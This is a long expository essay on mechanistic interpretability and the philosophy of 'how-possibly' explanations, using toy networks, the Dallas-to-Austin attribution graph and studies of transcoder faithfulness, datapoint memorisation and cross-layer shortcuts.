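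Compiled networks are poor evidence about training. Evan, who worked with Adrià Garriga-Alonso in the MATS research programme, points out that Tracr's weights have a very different distribution from those produced by gradient descent, the usual training method. Some researchers therefore train a network to contain a circuit they have chosen. They copy internal states from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and penalise the network whenever its output differs from what the chosen circuit would give after the same swap. Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that such a network could still use parts outside the circuit, so they added a penalty for that too. The resulting weights resemble those of ordinary networks, and gradient descent found them, but with penalties that ordinary training lacks. The result therefore falls somewhere between the claim about architecture and the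 claim about training.

It is better to find the circuit in a similar network that had ordinary training. *Modeling the Possible* (Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions a suggestion by Ylwa Sjölin Wirling that applies here: if a model is similar to a real thing in the relevant ways, what happens in the model can show what is possible for the real thing. It also mentions the old question of whether evolution would turn out the same if the tape of life were replayed. Nobody can rerun evolution, but anyone with a modest computer can retrain a small network from new random weights and see whether the same circuit appears. Retraining a large language model costs too much, so researchers usually have to compare different models, as with the Texas step in Gemma-2-2B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. How much such a comparison proves depends on how similar the models and their training are.

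Only work on the network itself can establish the last claim. Evan illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. It might add the first two and then the third, or all three at once. To test the two-stage account, researchers could run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the state that supposedly carries the sum of the first two, 9. They would then run it on 1, 2 and 3 and insert the recorded state at the same place. If the account is right, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12, and any other output counts against it.

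### Adding two digits

A smaller example can go through all four claims. Imagine a network that adds two digits. It has 20 inputs, ten for each digit, and exactly two of them are on at a time. It has one hidden layer of 40 ReLU neurons and 19 outputs, one for each sum from 0 to 18, and its answer is the output with the highest score. Researchers trained it on 80 of the 100 possible additions, and it now gets all 100 right. It might do this in any of five ways:

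- With a full table, the network has a separate neuron for each of the 100 pairs of digits.
- With a shared table, it has also memorised an answer for each pair, but each neuron helps to store many answers.
- By counting, it starts at the first digit and goes up by one as many times as the second digit requires.
- By magnitude, it turns each digit into an amount proportional to its value and adds the amounts.
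- By rotation, it turns each digit into an angle on a dial with 19 positions and adds the angles.

Each of these mechanisms is possible in some network, but this network's architecture rules out two of them. A full table needs 100 neurons, and this network has 40. Counting takes up to nine steps, each using the result of the one before, and a single hidden layer cannot carry out such a sequence. Both eliminations follow deductively from the architecture, so no experiment is necessary.

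Magnitude fits easily, as one can show by building it. A single neuron is enough if the weight from each input equals the value of its digit, because its activation $m$ is then the sum of the two digits. Each output $s$ receives the score

$$2sm - s^2$$

which is highest when $s = m$. For 3 + 5, the outputs 7, 8 and 9 score 63, 64 and 63. Rotation fits too. Each neuron can have its own direction on the dial and respond according to how well the two angles line up with it, and suitable output weights then recover the combined angle. The number of neurons does not rule out a shared table.

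The training data counts heavily against the shared table. The researchers held back 20 additions from training, so a table could only contain guesses for them. Random guesses among 19 outputs would all be right less than once in $10^{25}$ attempts. Magnitude and rotation both extend to new pairs. Rotation also has a precedent, since in 2023 Nanda and colleagues found a circuit of this type in a small transformer that they had trained on addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock. That network had a different architecture and a slightly different task, so the precedent makes rotation a serious rival here but doesn't show that this network uses it.

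Researchers can separate the last two by multiplying the activation of every hidden neuron by 1.5. In the magnitude circuit, the sum for 3 + 5 rises from 8 to 12, and the network answers 12. In the rotation circuit, as long as the outputs have no constant terms, every score grows by the same factor, so the highest score remains the highest and the answer is still 8.

If the network answers 12, that rules out the rotation circuit and leaves only the magnitude circuit. But the list included only the five candidates someone had thought of, and Evan warns that training may produce an implementation nobody has imagined. An answer of 10 would fit neither circuit and would suggest that the list was incomplete.

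### How a false circuit can be possible when every weight is known

The researchers in this example had the weights all along. Together with the input, the weights determine every activation and the result of every intervention. If the network adds magnitudes, a network with exactly these weights could not have been adding by rotation. It is therefore puzzling that rotation seemed possible before the test.

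One answer is that rotation is an objective possibility for networks of this architecture, since other weights would have produced it. But this makes rotation possible only for similar networks. Epistemic possibility works better, as long as we don't count everything that follows from what people know as part of their knowledge. Otherwise, anyone with a copy of the weights would already know that rotation was false.

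Nobody's knowledge is like that, as an episode from the history of mathematics shows. In 1644 Marin Mersenne listed $2^{67}-1$ as a prime number. It has only 21 digits, and he could have written it out in full. In 1876 Édouard Lucas proved that it was not prime, without finding any factors. Frank Nelson Cole presented them in 1903:

$$2^{67}-1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

It was never objectively possible for this number to be prime, and Cole had no data that Mersenne lacked. Still, before 1876 a careful mathematician could reasonably have said that it might be prime, because nobody had shown that it wasn't. A false circuit is possible in the same sense, relative to what people have worked out from the weights but not relative to everything the weights imply.

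Lacking data is a different problem from failing to see what the data imply. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* makes a similar distinction. It says that people sometimes stop finding a thing impossible because they correct a misunderstanding of what their beliefs imply, but more often they have to change the beliefs. A biologist who studies an ancient population usually lacks data, because nobody recorded its size and the traces may be gone. Outsiders who study Claude 3.5 Haiku also lack data, because Anthropic has not published the weights. Anthropic's researchers have the weights but cannot see most of what follows from them. Even when they intervene on the model, a computer is calculating a consequence of numbers they already have. The intervention feels like an experiment because they cannot predict the result without running it.

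How much this matters depends on the size of the network. The digit adder has 100 possible inputs and 40 hidden neurons, so a person could print all 4,000 activations and look for the pattern. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Researchers can run only a tiny sample of these, so their conclusions about the rest carry ordinary statistical uncertainty, even though the weights determine what the model does on every prompt.

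Some disagreements would persist after any amount of data collection or calculation. Two people might agree on all 4,000 activations of the digit adder and on the result of every intervention, yet one might say that it adds magnitudes and the other that it uses a compact table whose entries happen to lie along a line. They disagree about how abstractly to describe the computation and about when two descriptions refer to the same steps.

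## Strength of evidence, amount of detail and level of description

An outsider might call both of these accounts of the digit adder "merely possible", although they differ only in how they describe it. People also use the phrase for an untested guess and for an incomplete diagram. An account of a circuit can have any one of these problems without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

### Evidence and detail

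In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver rates models of mechanisms on two scales, one of which runs from how-possibly to how-actually. A how-possibly model is a loosely constrained conjecture about parts that would produce the behaviour, and the person who proposes it may have no idea whether those parts exist. A how-actually model describes the real parts, what they do and how they are organised. How-plausibly models fall between the two and are more or less consistent with what people know about the parts and their organisation.

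Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, because sliding one along the other adds lengths and $\log ab = \log a + \log b$, but most people do not multiply that way. Similarly, a programmer could simulate part of the visual system in the programming language LISP without supposing that the brain runs LISP's basic operations. Early advocates of artificial neural networks wanted to do better, and argued that their models were biologically plausible because the nodes resembled neurons. Craver notes that later debate showed how far the models were from real nervous systems.

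Craver's other scale runs from a sketch to an ideally complete description. A sketch has gaps, some of which are hard to see because filler terms cover them. Writers can use "activate", "encode" and "represent" to indicate that something happens without specifying what. These terms do no harm while everyone remembers that they are placeholders, but people who forget this have only an illusion of understanding. An ideally complete description would have no gaps, but Craver thinks it would be too unwieldy to enlighten anyone. Useful models mostly lie in between, and he calls these schemata.

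The arrows in the Dallas diagram can easily introduce a filler term. When "'Texas' promotes 'say Austin'" describes the local replacement model, "promotes" is short for a sum of products that anyone with the graph can look up. But "promotes" is a filler term when the sentence describes Claude 3.5 Haiku, because nobody has identified which of that network's own weights produce the effect.

The amount of detail in an explanation doesn't show whether it is true. Craver's main example is the 1952 Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley had in mind a mechanism with exactly three activating particles and one blocking particle, but said that the success of their equations was no evidence for it. Similarly, someone could describe a rotation circuit for the digit adder down to the angle of every neuron. If the network adds magnitudes instead, that whole description is false,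 while "It turns the digits into amounts and adds them" is true despite leaving out nearly everything.

Weiskopf argues in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* that we cannot tell where a model belongs on the scale from how-possibly to how-actually by examining the model alone. An untested conjecture may happen to be accurate, so the difference must lie in the evidence for the model rather than in its accuracy. If two teams draw the same circuit, one by guesswork and the other after a year of experiments, then on Weiskopf's reading the guess is a how-possibly model and the tested circuit is close to how-actually.

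Weiskopf admits that the terminology is uncomfortable. "How actually" sounds like a claim about the world, but on a purely evidential reading, a well-supported model would count as how-actually even if it were false. It seems better to keep the term's ordinary meaning, so that a how-actually explanation is one that correctly describes how a phenomenon comes about. Whether anyone is entitled to put a given circuit forward as one then depends on the evidence. This keeps Weiskopf's main point, because we still can't tell whether a circuit is a how-actually explanation just by inspecting it.

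Weiskopf also finds that the scale from sketch to complete description mixes what he calls correctness and grain. A correct model includes no parts that the system lacks and omits none that it has. Grain is the size of the parts. A model that divides the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, into three regions is correct but coarser than one that divides it into many cell types and layers with their connections. Omissions are harder to classify, because leaving out a part makes a model wrong only if that part matters to the question. Models of how neurons release their chemical messengers, for example, harmlessly leave out many structures inside the cell.

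Error nodes in an attribution graph may stand for small corrections scattered over the network, in which case a diagram without them is correct but less detailed. They could also hide a second route that contributes most of the output, and the diagram would then be incorrect, however many features it names.

### The stripes of the tiger bush

In parts of south-west Niger, vegetation grows in regular bands separated by nearly bare ground. Ecologists call this pattern tiger bush because it looks like a tiger's coat from the air. It occurs with many different plants and soils, and the bands don't match any variation in the ground beneath them. In *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, Bokulich (2014) used ecologists' simulations of the pattern to argue that both sides of the debate about how-possibly explanation had neglected the level of abstraction.

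Some of these simulations descend from Alan Turing's work of 1952, which showed that two substances that react together and spread at different speeds can turn an almost uniform mixture into a regular pattern. Others rely on differential flow, in which one ingredient moves past another that stays roughly where it is. Klausmeier (1999), in *Regular and Irregular Patterns in Semiarid Vegetation*, needed only two equations, one for water $w$ and one for plants $n$. In simplified units they are

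$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial t} = a - w - wn^2 + v\frac{\partial w}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial n}{\partial t} = wn^2 - mn + \frac{\partial^2 n}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 n}{\partial y^2}$$

Rain adds water at rate $a$, some evaporates, plants take up $wn^2$, and the rest runs downhill at speed $v$. Plants grow on the water they take up, die at rate $m$ and spread to neighbouring ground. Because uptake rises with the square of plant density $n$, a dense patch gets more water per plant than a thin one, so it grows denser and leaves less for the ground below it. This produces stripes on a hillside, while on flat ground the model gives irregular patches that grow from slight bumps in the terrain.

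Other modellers track the water above and below the surface separately. In their simulations, water sinks into planted soil faster than into bare soil, so surface water flows towards the plants. These simulations also produce realistic patterns, so a resemblance to the aerial photographs cannot show which simulation has the mechanism right.

Bokulich answers that people can ask about the stripes at different levels of abstraction and with different alternatives in mind. Someone may want to know whether the plants and water organise themselves or whether the stripes copy a pattern already in the soil. There is good evidence for self-organisation, since the stripes appear even without such a pattern. An ecologist may instead want to know exactly how the water moves, a finer question on which there are still competing simulations. So an abstract explanation can be how-actually while the more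 detailed explanations that fall under it remain how-possibly. In *Models and Explanation*, Bokulich (2017) concludes more generally that scientists can establish an abstractly specified mechanism more easily than a finely specified one.

Probability theory gives a simple reason for this. Let $A$ be the abstract account, let $F_1, F_2, \dots$ be all the finer ways in which it could be true, no two of them true together, and let $E$ be the evidence. Then

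$$P(A \mid E) = P(F_1 \mid E) + P(F_2 \mid E) + \cdots$$

For example, if three mutually exclusive detailed accounts have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 15%, an abstract account that covers all three has a probability of 95%, even though the most probable detailed account is only 50% likely.

Bokulich directs part of this against Craver, who writes that a model must correctly characterise the details of the mechanism. She takes him to be demanding a lot of detail, but he may only have meant that whatever details a model gives must be right, which would fit his remark that complete descriptions enlighten nobody. If so, they disagree less than they seem to, but a mechanist can still object that abstraction makes it too easy to give a how-actually explanation. "Plants and water interact in some way that produces stripes" is hard to refute because it contains so little detail. Carried far enough,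 abstraction would make "something about its weights leads the network to answer 'Austin'" a how-actually explanation.

Her best reply comes from her general account of how models explain. A model has to capture correctly how the outcome depends on other things, so that scientists can use it to work out what would have happened if those things had been different. They also have to justify trusting it for the purpose at hand. Self-organisation meets this standard, since it implies that stripes would still form on a hillside with perfectly even soil, whereas on the copying account they would not. The remark about weights can be used to answer hardly any such questions. Abstraction still has a drawback on this view, because an ecologist who knows only that the stripes organise themselves cannot say what would happen if the bare soil absorbed water faster. Anyone who offers an abstract how-actually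 explanation should therefore state which alternatives it excludes.

### True parts that do not explain

A model can also describe an outcome and its supposed cause correctly and still fail to explain the outcome by that cause. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, argues that this is true of Schelling's checkerboard model. Households in that model have a small preference for similar neighbours, wanting at least 30%, or three out of eight. Those with fewer move, which causes others to move.

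Verreault-Julien accepts that real cities are segregated and that a moderate preference for similar neighbours can segregate a city, since the model still produces segregation under many changes to its assumptions. But he argues that the segregation of real cities is not actually due to this preference, because they would be segregated even if nobody had it. Surveys of American cities found that many people want a good deal more than three similar neighbours in eight, and housing discrimination is another likely cause. He compares the preference to the fragility of a well-wrapped mug that someone smashes with enormous force. The mug's fragility does not explain why it broke, since the blow would have broken a sturdy mug too.

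In this case, only the "because" is merely possible. The possibility is also objective, since Verreault-Julien doubts that moderate preferences, given what is now known, could be the real explanation, but they could segregate a city in a world not very different from this one.

His test, which asks whether the outcome would have occurred without the supposed cause, can miss a real cause when another is sufficient for the same outcome. If two lamps light a desk, the page may stay readable when either is switched off, though both were lighting it. Verreault-Julien allows that segregation may also have several sufficient causes, and adds that moderate preferences would then be, at best, an explanation that nobody is in a position to establish.

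Both points apply to the Dallas prompt. If a researcher turns a "Texas" feature up far beyond its normal strength and the score of "Austin" rises, the feature can raise that score, but it may be too weak to matter on the unaltered prompt. If someone removes the feature and the network still answers "Austin", the feature may still have been contributing, because a shortcut may have been enough by itself. In that case, the change in the score of "Austin" is more informative than the answer.

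### The Dallas graph at three levels

Readers of the Dallas graph can take it to support any of these claims about Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. The network finds the state before the city. It works out Texas on the way to "Austin", and at least part of the support for "Austin" depends on that step.
2. A "Texas" feature and a "capital" feature jointly raise the score of "Austin".
3. The particular transcoder units in the graph do this, through the particular weights that the graph gives them.

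"At least part" leaves room for the shortcuts that Lindsey and colleagues found alongside the two-step route.

The claim about the state is the most abstract, and part of the evidence for it concerns timing. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, GPT-J and Llama 3, on questions that need two, three or four steps. They copied an internal state from the model's run on a question into a second prompt, designed to make the model put the state's contents into words, and noted the earliest layer at which each answer could be read. On two-step questions in Llama 3, the intermediate answer became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the token that names the subject, and the final answer at layer 10.1, at the last token. On four-step questions the order could reverse, with the final answer readable at layer 4.2 and the first intermediate answer at layer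 5.6.

Liu and colleagues found no such reversal for two-step questions, so the state-first account looks strongest for questions like the Dallas prompt. In their unfiltered figures for GPT-J, however, the final answer became readable at the subject token slightly earlier than the intermediate one, at layer 3.8 compared with 4.4. Readings from such early layers are noisy, but one would also expect this order if the model sometimes recalled the answer directly from the subject.

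Timing alone cannot show that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the state, because a network can contain information that it does not use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of this from both brains and artificial networks. Showing that the model uses the state requires changing the state inside the network and seeing whether the answer changes to match, as it did when Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California and got "Sacramento". This test does not require finding the exact units, only an intervention that changes the state and leaves the rest of the computation roughly intact.

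The claim about two features needs more evidence. "Texas" and "capital" must be separate features in the original network that researchers can change independently, and each must do what its label suggests. Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance, which means that changing it alters the behaviour, from its causal role, which is what it does. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a certain brain region stops the song at once, but birds with permanent damage there soon sing again. The silencing had disturbed other regions downstream, so its immediate effect was weak evidence of what the silenced region does. How the parts depend on one another, which Hu and colleagues call organisation, is a further question.

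"Jointly" is a claim about organisation, and it has two meanings. Each feature might add its own amount to the score regardless of the other, or each might need the other to have its full effect. Let $S(t,c)$ be the score of "Austin", where $t$ is 1 if the "Texas" feature is present and 0 if researchers have removed it, and $c$ does the same for "capital". The quantity

$$I = S(1,1) - S(1,0) - S(0,1) + S(0,0)$$

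is zero if the features simply add and positive if they do more together than separately. As an invented example, suppose that "Texas" and "capital" each supply an input of 2 to a "say Austin" feature, which passes on only what exceeds 3. Either alone produces nothing, while together they produce 1, so $I = 1$. Experimenters who remove one feature at a time cannot measure $I$, because $S(0,0)$ requires removing both.

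Claude 3.5 Haiku contains no transcoder units, so the claim about particular units must mean that something in the network corresponds to each unit and that the network's own weights connect these things the way the graph connects the units. An obvious check is to retrain the transcoder from different random starting weights (another seed) and see whether the same units appear again.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did this with transcoders of several sizes. They also looked for what they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors both point in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron in the original MLP. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run. With about a million features, only 22,000 did. Over 90% of neuron features recurred at both sizes, compared with about 9% of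 other features in the smaller transcoder and about 1% in the larger. Although neuron features recurred far more often, Shabalin and Piotrowski's claim that only neuron features recur is too strong, because around half of the recurring features in the largest transcoder were of the other kind.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared Jacobians, which measure how much a tiny change in each input to a layer changes each output. The transcoders' Jacobians agreed with those of the original MLP mainly where neuron features were responsible. This matters for the claim about weights because a unit can help produce the right output on a text and still respond wrongly when the input shifts a little. They studied open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, so their rates may not hold for the cross-layer transcoder behind the Dallas graph. But their results show what defenders of that graph would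 need to establish for each unit they name.

A unit that doesn't reappear when training is repeated may still have been tracking something. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it reconstructs a set of activations from itself instead of predicting a layer's output from its input. On average, a feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs. Most features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. Yet the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of activation space, even though the individual features differed. If transcoders behave similarly, the network might have a stable region for US states in which no single direction is the "Texas"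 feature. That discovery would refute the claim about particular units but not the claim about the state.

### Why support stays at one level

The claim about particular units entails the more abstract ones, so it can never be more probable than they are. It is tempting to suppose that evidence for the abstract claim must at least help the specific one a little. It can do the opposite. Suppose that, before a second transcoder is trained, a researcher gives these probabilities to three possibilities:

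| Possibility | Before | Chance of the result | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state step is real and works through exactly these units | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| The state step is real and works in some other way | 30% | 90% | 79% |
| There is no state step | 50% | 10% | 15% |

The new transcoder also yields a "Texas" group, but it is made up of different units. The figures are invented, except for the last column, which is calculated from the others by Bayes' rule. The probability of a state step rises from 50% to 85%, while the probability that this step works through the original units falls from 20% to 6%.

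Evidence from other networks also supports claims about the algorithm more strongly than claims about particular units. Patel and colleagues found the Texas step in Gemma-2-2B too, which makes it more credible that language models in general identify the state as an intermediate step. But their graphs contain none of the units in the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they provide very little evidence about those units. Hu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed.

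To support the claim about particular units, researchers would have to show that the original network's layers compute their outputs through steps that correspond to the transcoder's. Training pushes a transcoder to match those outputs, but not the steps that produce them.

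## How a replacement model can match a network and compute differently

Selection sort orders a list by finding the smallest item, swapping it with the first one, and repeating this with the rest of the list. Insertion sort takes each item in turn and moves it back to its place among the items before it. Given 2, 3, 1, both finish with 1, 2, 3. But after one step, selection sort has 1, 3, 2 in memory, while insertion sort still has 2, 3, 1 because the 3 already belongs after the 2.

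*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, uses sorting to explain how an accurate transcoder can mislead. A replacement model is mechanistically faithful to the extent that it computes its results by the same steps as the original network. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder with no error on its training texts might still have learned a different function, which could go badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Even a transcoder that gave the right output for every input might compute it by different steps.

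*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism, an animal that biologists study in place of another species. It adds that output matching tests behaviour, so two mechanisms that always give the same output pass equally well.

To test whether the local replacement model takes the same steps as the original network, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both in the same way and compared the resulting changes in later layers. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was about 0.8 one layer after the disturbance, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

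### A feature that the network lacks

Olah's example starts from a network whose workings are completely known. It returns the absolute value of each input, with two neurons per input:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For an input of 0.7, the first neuron gives 0.7 and the second gives 0. For −0.7, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. Olah trained transcoders on examples in which each input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoders recovered these neurons almost exactly.

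Olah then repeated one particular example many times in the training data:

$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$$

When $p$ made up 5% of the examples, the transcoder developed an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The product $p \cdot x$ is the sum of the first three inputs, and training sets the numbers $\lambda$ and $b$. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original network has no such feature, since it treats $p$ like any other input.

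To see why training favours such a feature, let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On $p$ the feature's activation is $3 - 2 = 1$, so it correctly adds 1 to each of the first three outputs. The ordinary features would also get this right, but three of them would have to be active instead of one, and the training loss penalises activity. The datapoint feature also rarely interferes with anything else, because it fires only when the first three inputs add up to more than 2. If each input is non-zero a tenth of the time, that happens in about one in 48,000 of the random examples.

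If the ordinary features still fired on $p$, the output would be too large. Olah found that the transcoder had tilted them away from $p$ so that they no longer fired on it.

Olah measures how far a feature $f$ has memorised $p$ by

$$m(f,p) = \text{ReLU}\big(y_f(p)\cdot \hat{p} - \max_j\, y_f(p)\cdot e_j\big)$$

where $y_f(p)$ is what the feature adds to the output on $p$, $\hat{p}$ is $p$ scaled to length 1, and $e_j$ is the direction of the $j$th output, for the first three outputs. A feature scores above zero if its contribution lines up better with $p$ as a whole than with any single output. The datapoint feature in the example scores $\sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.73$. An ordinary feature that adds 1 to the first output scores zero, because $0.58 - 1$ is negative.

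The transcoder memorises a point in this way only if the point recurs in its training data and there is pressure for sparsity. Olah varied both and found that their product determined how much memorisation occurred. Both conditions are normal in practice, since transcoders train under a sparsity penalty and web text contains many exact repeats, such as software licences and legal notices.

This makes memorisation hard to interpret in an attribution graph. Language models do memorise some passages, and a feature for one of those passages is correct. But the same feature can appear when the transcoder has memorised a passage that the network has not. If the Dallas graph had contained a single feature for the whole sentence, it could not have shown whether the network had memorised the sentence or only the transcoder had.

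### Matching how the output changes

A datapoint feature gives the right output on $p$ but responds wrongly to small changes. If the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, the network's first three outputs become 1.1, 1 and 1. With the illustrative values, the datapoint feature makes all three 1.1. The Jacobians at $p$, restricted to these inputs and outputs, show the difference:

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

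Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

In the example this comes to 6, one for each entry off the diagonal. Computing whole Jacobians for a language model would take an extremely large amount of computation, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and penalises the difference between the results. Averaged over many choices of $v$, this is equivalent to comparing the whole Jacobians, up to a constant. In the toy problem the penalty eliminated the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three inputs remained slightly tilted.

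Jacobians are useful for comparing single layers. At any input, the Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum over its active neurons, and each neuron's term combines its input and output weights. The sum does not depend on arbitrary choices such as the order of the neurons. So if two layers have the same Jacobian on a wide range of inputs, they can differ only slightly in how they work. This argument does not extend to a stack of layers, because different sequences of steps can compute the same function and therefore have the same overall Jacobian.

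A transcoder can also get around a penalty on total activation by using a feature with very large weights and a very negative bias. The feature is barely active, so it adds little to the penalty, but it contributes a great deal to the Jacobian. Olah used a penalty closer to a plain count of active features, which reduces this problem.

A perfect match is also undesirable if the network uses superposition. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When that feature is active, Olah would expect the Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones that are by-products of the sharing. A readable replacement should leave out the by-products. This makes it hard to say how close a match is enough, and Olah asks readers to hold all these claims with low confidence.

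The results are less encouraging on a real network. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the original layers in the same 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues used. The agreement appeared to get worse as the transcoders got larger, even though larger transcoders usually reconstruct the output better. Some mismatch is unavoidable because a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the layer it imitates can respond in many more. The paper proposes a replacement whose units each apply a whole linear transformation to the input, and its Jacobians agreed with the original's considerably better than the transcoders' did.

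### Two steps or one

Olah argues that a transcoder cannot compute very differently from the network, because researchers replace the network one step at a time, and each transcoder has to produce the right result for its own layer after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that must agree on the contents of memory after every step are probably the same program. They would have to agree on many lists, though. For example, selection sort and insertion sort both turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2 in their first step.

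The bound is looser for a cross-layer transcoder because a first-layer feature can directly supply the tenth layer's output. Similarly, someone with a table showing what a sorting program should have in memory at each stage, for every possible starting list, could match every stage without sorting anything.

In 2026 a group of researchers tested this on a network small enough to check completely. It has four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes

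$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers chose the weights by hand, so nobody had to guess how the network worked. Its first layer has four neurons, which detect the two ways in which each pair can differ:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

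The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The 16 possible inputs fall into four groups:

| Inputs | Cases | $e+f$ | $g+h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a \neq b$ and $c \neq d$ | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a \neq b$ and $c = d$ | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a = b$ and $c \neq d$ | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $a = b$ and $c = d$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. Under enough pressure for sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used only eight first-layer features, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer at once. The other four detected when a pair matched, and cancelled the corresponding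 results.

It is easy to construct a table of this kind for the final answer:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$$
$$\qquad + \text{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3)$$

In each true case exactly one term equals 1, and in the other 12 cases every term is 0. No XOR appears as an intermediate result.

An attribution graph from this transcoder would show the inputs connected directly to the answer. In the network, the answer depends on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and the network fails if researchers cut the connection between its layers. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network did better. The second layer's transcoder used only those four values, as the real neuron does, although the original inputs were also available in the residual stream.

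### Why the loss favours the shortcut

Nothing in the training loss rewards keeping an intermediate step, and the sparsity penalty makes it cheap to skip one. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty for a feature is proportional to

$$\tanh(c \cdot \|W\| \cdot a)$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $c$ is a constant, and $W$ consists of all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. The length of $W$ grows slowly as a feature writes to more layers. If each decoder vector has length 1, writing to two layers gives a length of $\sqrt{2}$, and writing to 16 gives only 4.

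With $c = 1$ and $a = 1$, a feature that writes to one layer adds 0.76 to the penalty. Having it write to a second layer as well adds only 0.13 more, for a total of 0.89, while a separate feature in that second layer would add 0.76. So once a first-layer feature is active, using it to produce part of a later layer's output too adds little to the penalty.

Tables grow quickly, which limits how far this can go. For two pairs of inputs, the two-step network uses five neurons and a table of the true cases needs four entries. For ten pairs, the two-step design would need 21 neurons and the table 1,024 entries. A transcoder for a language model could not store most of the model's computation this way, and the researchers acknowledge that a problem with 16 inputs may exaggerate the danger.

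Tables do appear in transcoders for real language models, though. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which Ameisen and colleagues mislabeled, is an entry in such a table. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues cite other work suggesting that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can add them. They call the table accurate in a sense, but think it misses this structure and wastes many features.

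### Whether it matters if the outputs agree

A reader of the Boolean experiment pointed out that a single layer can compute this function perfectly well and asked whether it matters which circuit one is looking at. One of the experimenters replied that a one-step account cannot be faithful to a two-step circuit. On this view, a cross-layer transcoder is meant to teach people how the original network solved the task, and perfect reconstruction alone does not do that.

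Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. The one-step formula above still agrees with the two-step network on every combination of inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. They differ only outside that range. For example, when $a = 2$, $b = -1$, $c = 0.25$ and $d = -0.25$, the network gives 1 and the formula gives 0.5.

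According to the experimenters, a replacement model could agree with the network on all inputs and still compute differently. They gave the example of two models that multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Comparing their answers on new multiplication problems would not show which model used which method.

The second reader has a point if the only aim is to predict outputs. But a circuit also predicts what happens when someone changes the network's internals. Suppose all the inputs stay within the range where the two accounts agree, and someone sets $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to zero. The two-step network can then never output "true", whereas the one-step account predicts no change. People who want to edit a model, or to know whether it calculates an answer or recalls one, need the account that predicts the effect of such changes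 correctly.

### Signs of shortcuts in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

The same researchers looked for the effect in language models. They trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of ordinary transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer, of which 12 to 15 were active on average. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The ordinary transcoders, which were also trained jointly, had similar numbers in every layer.

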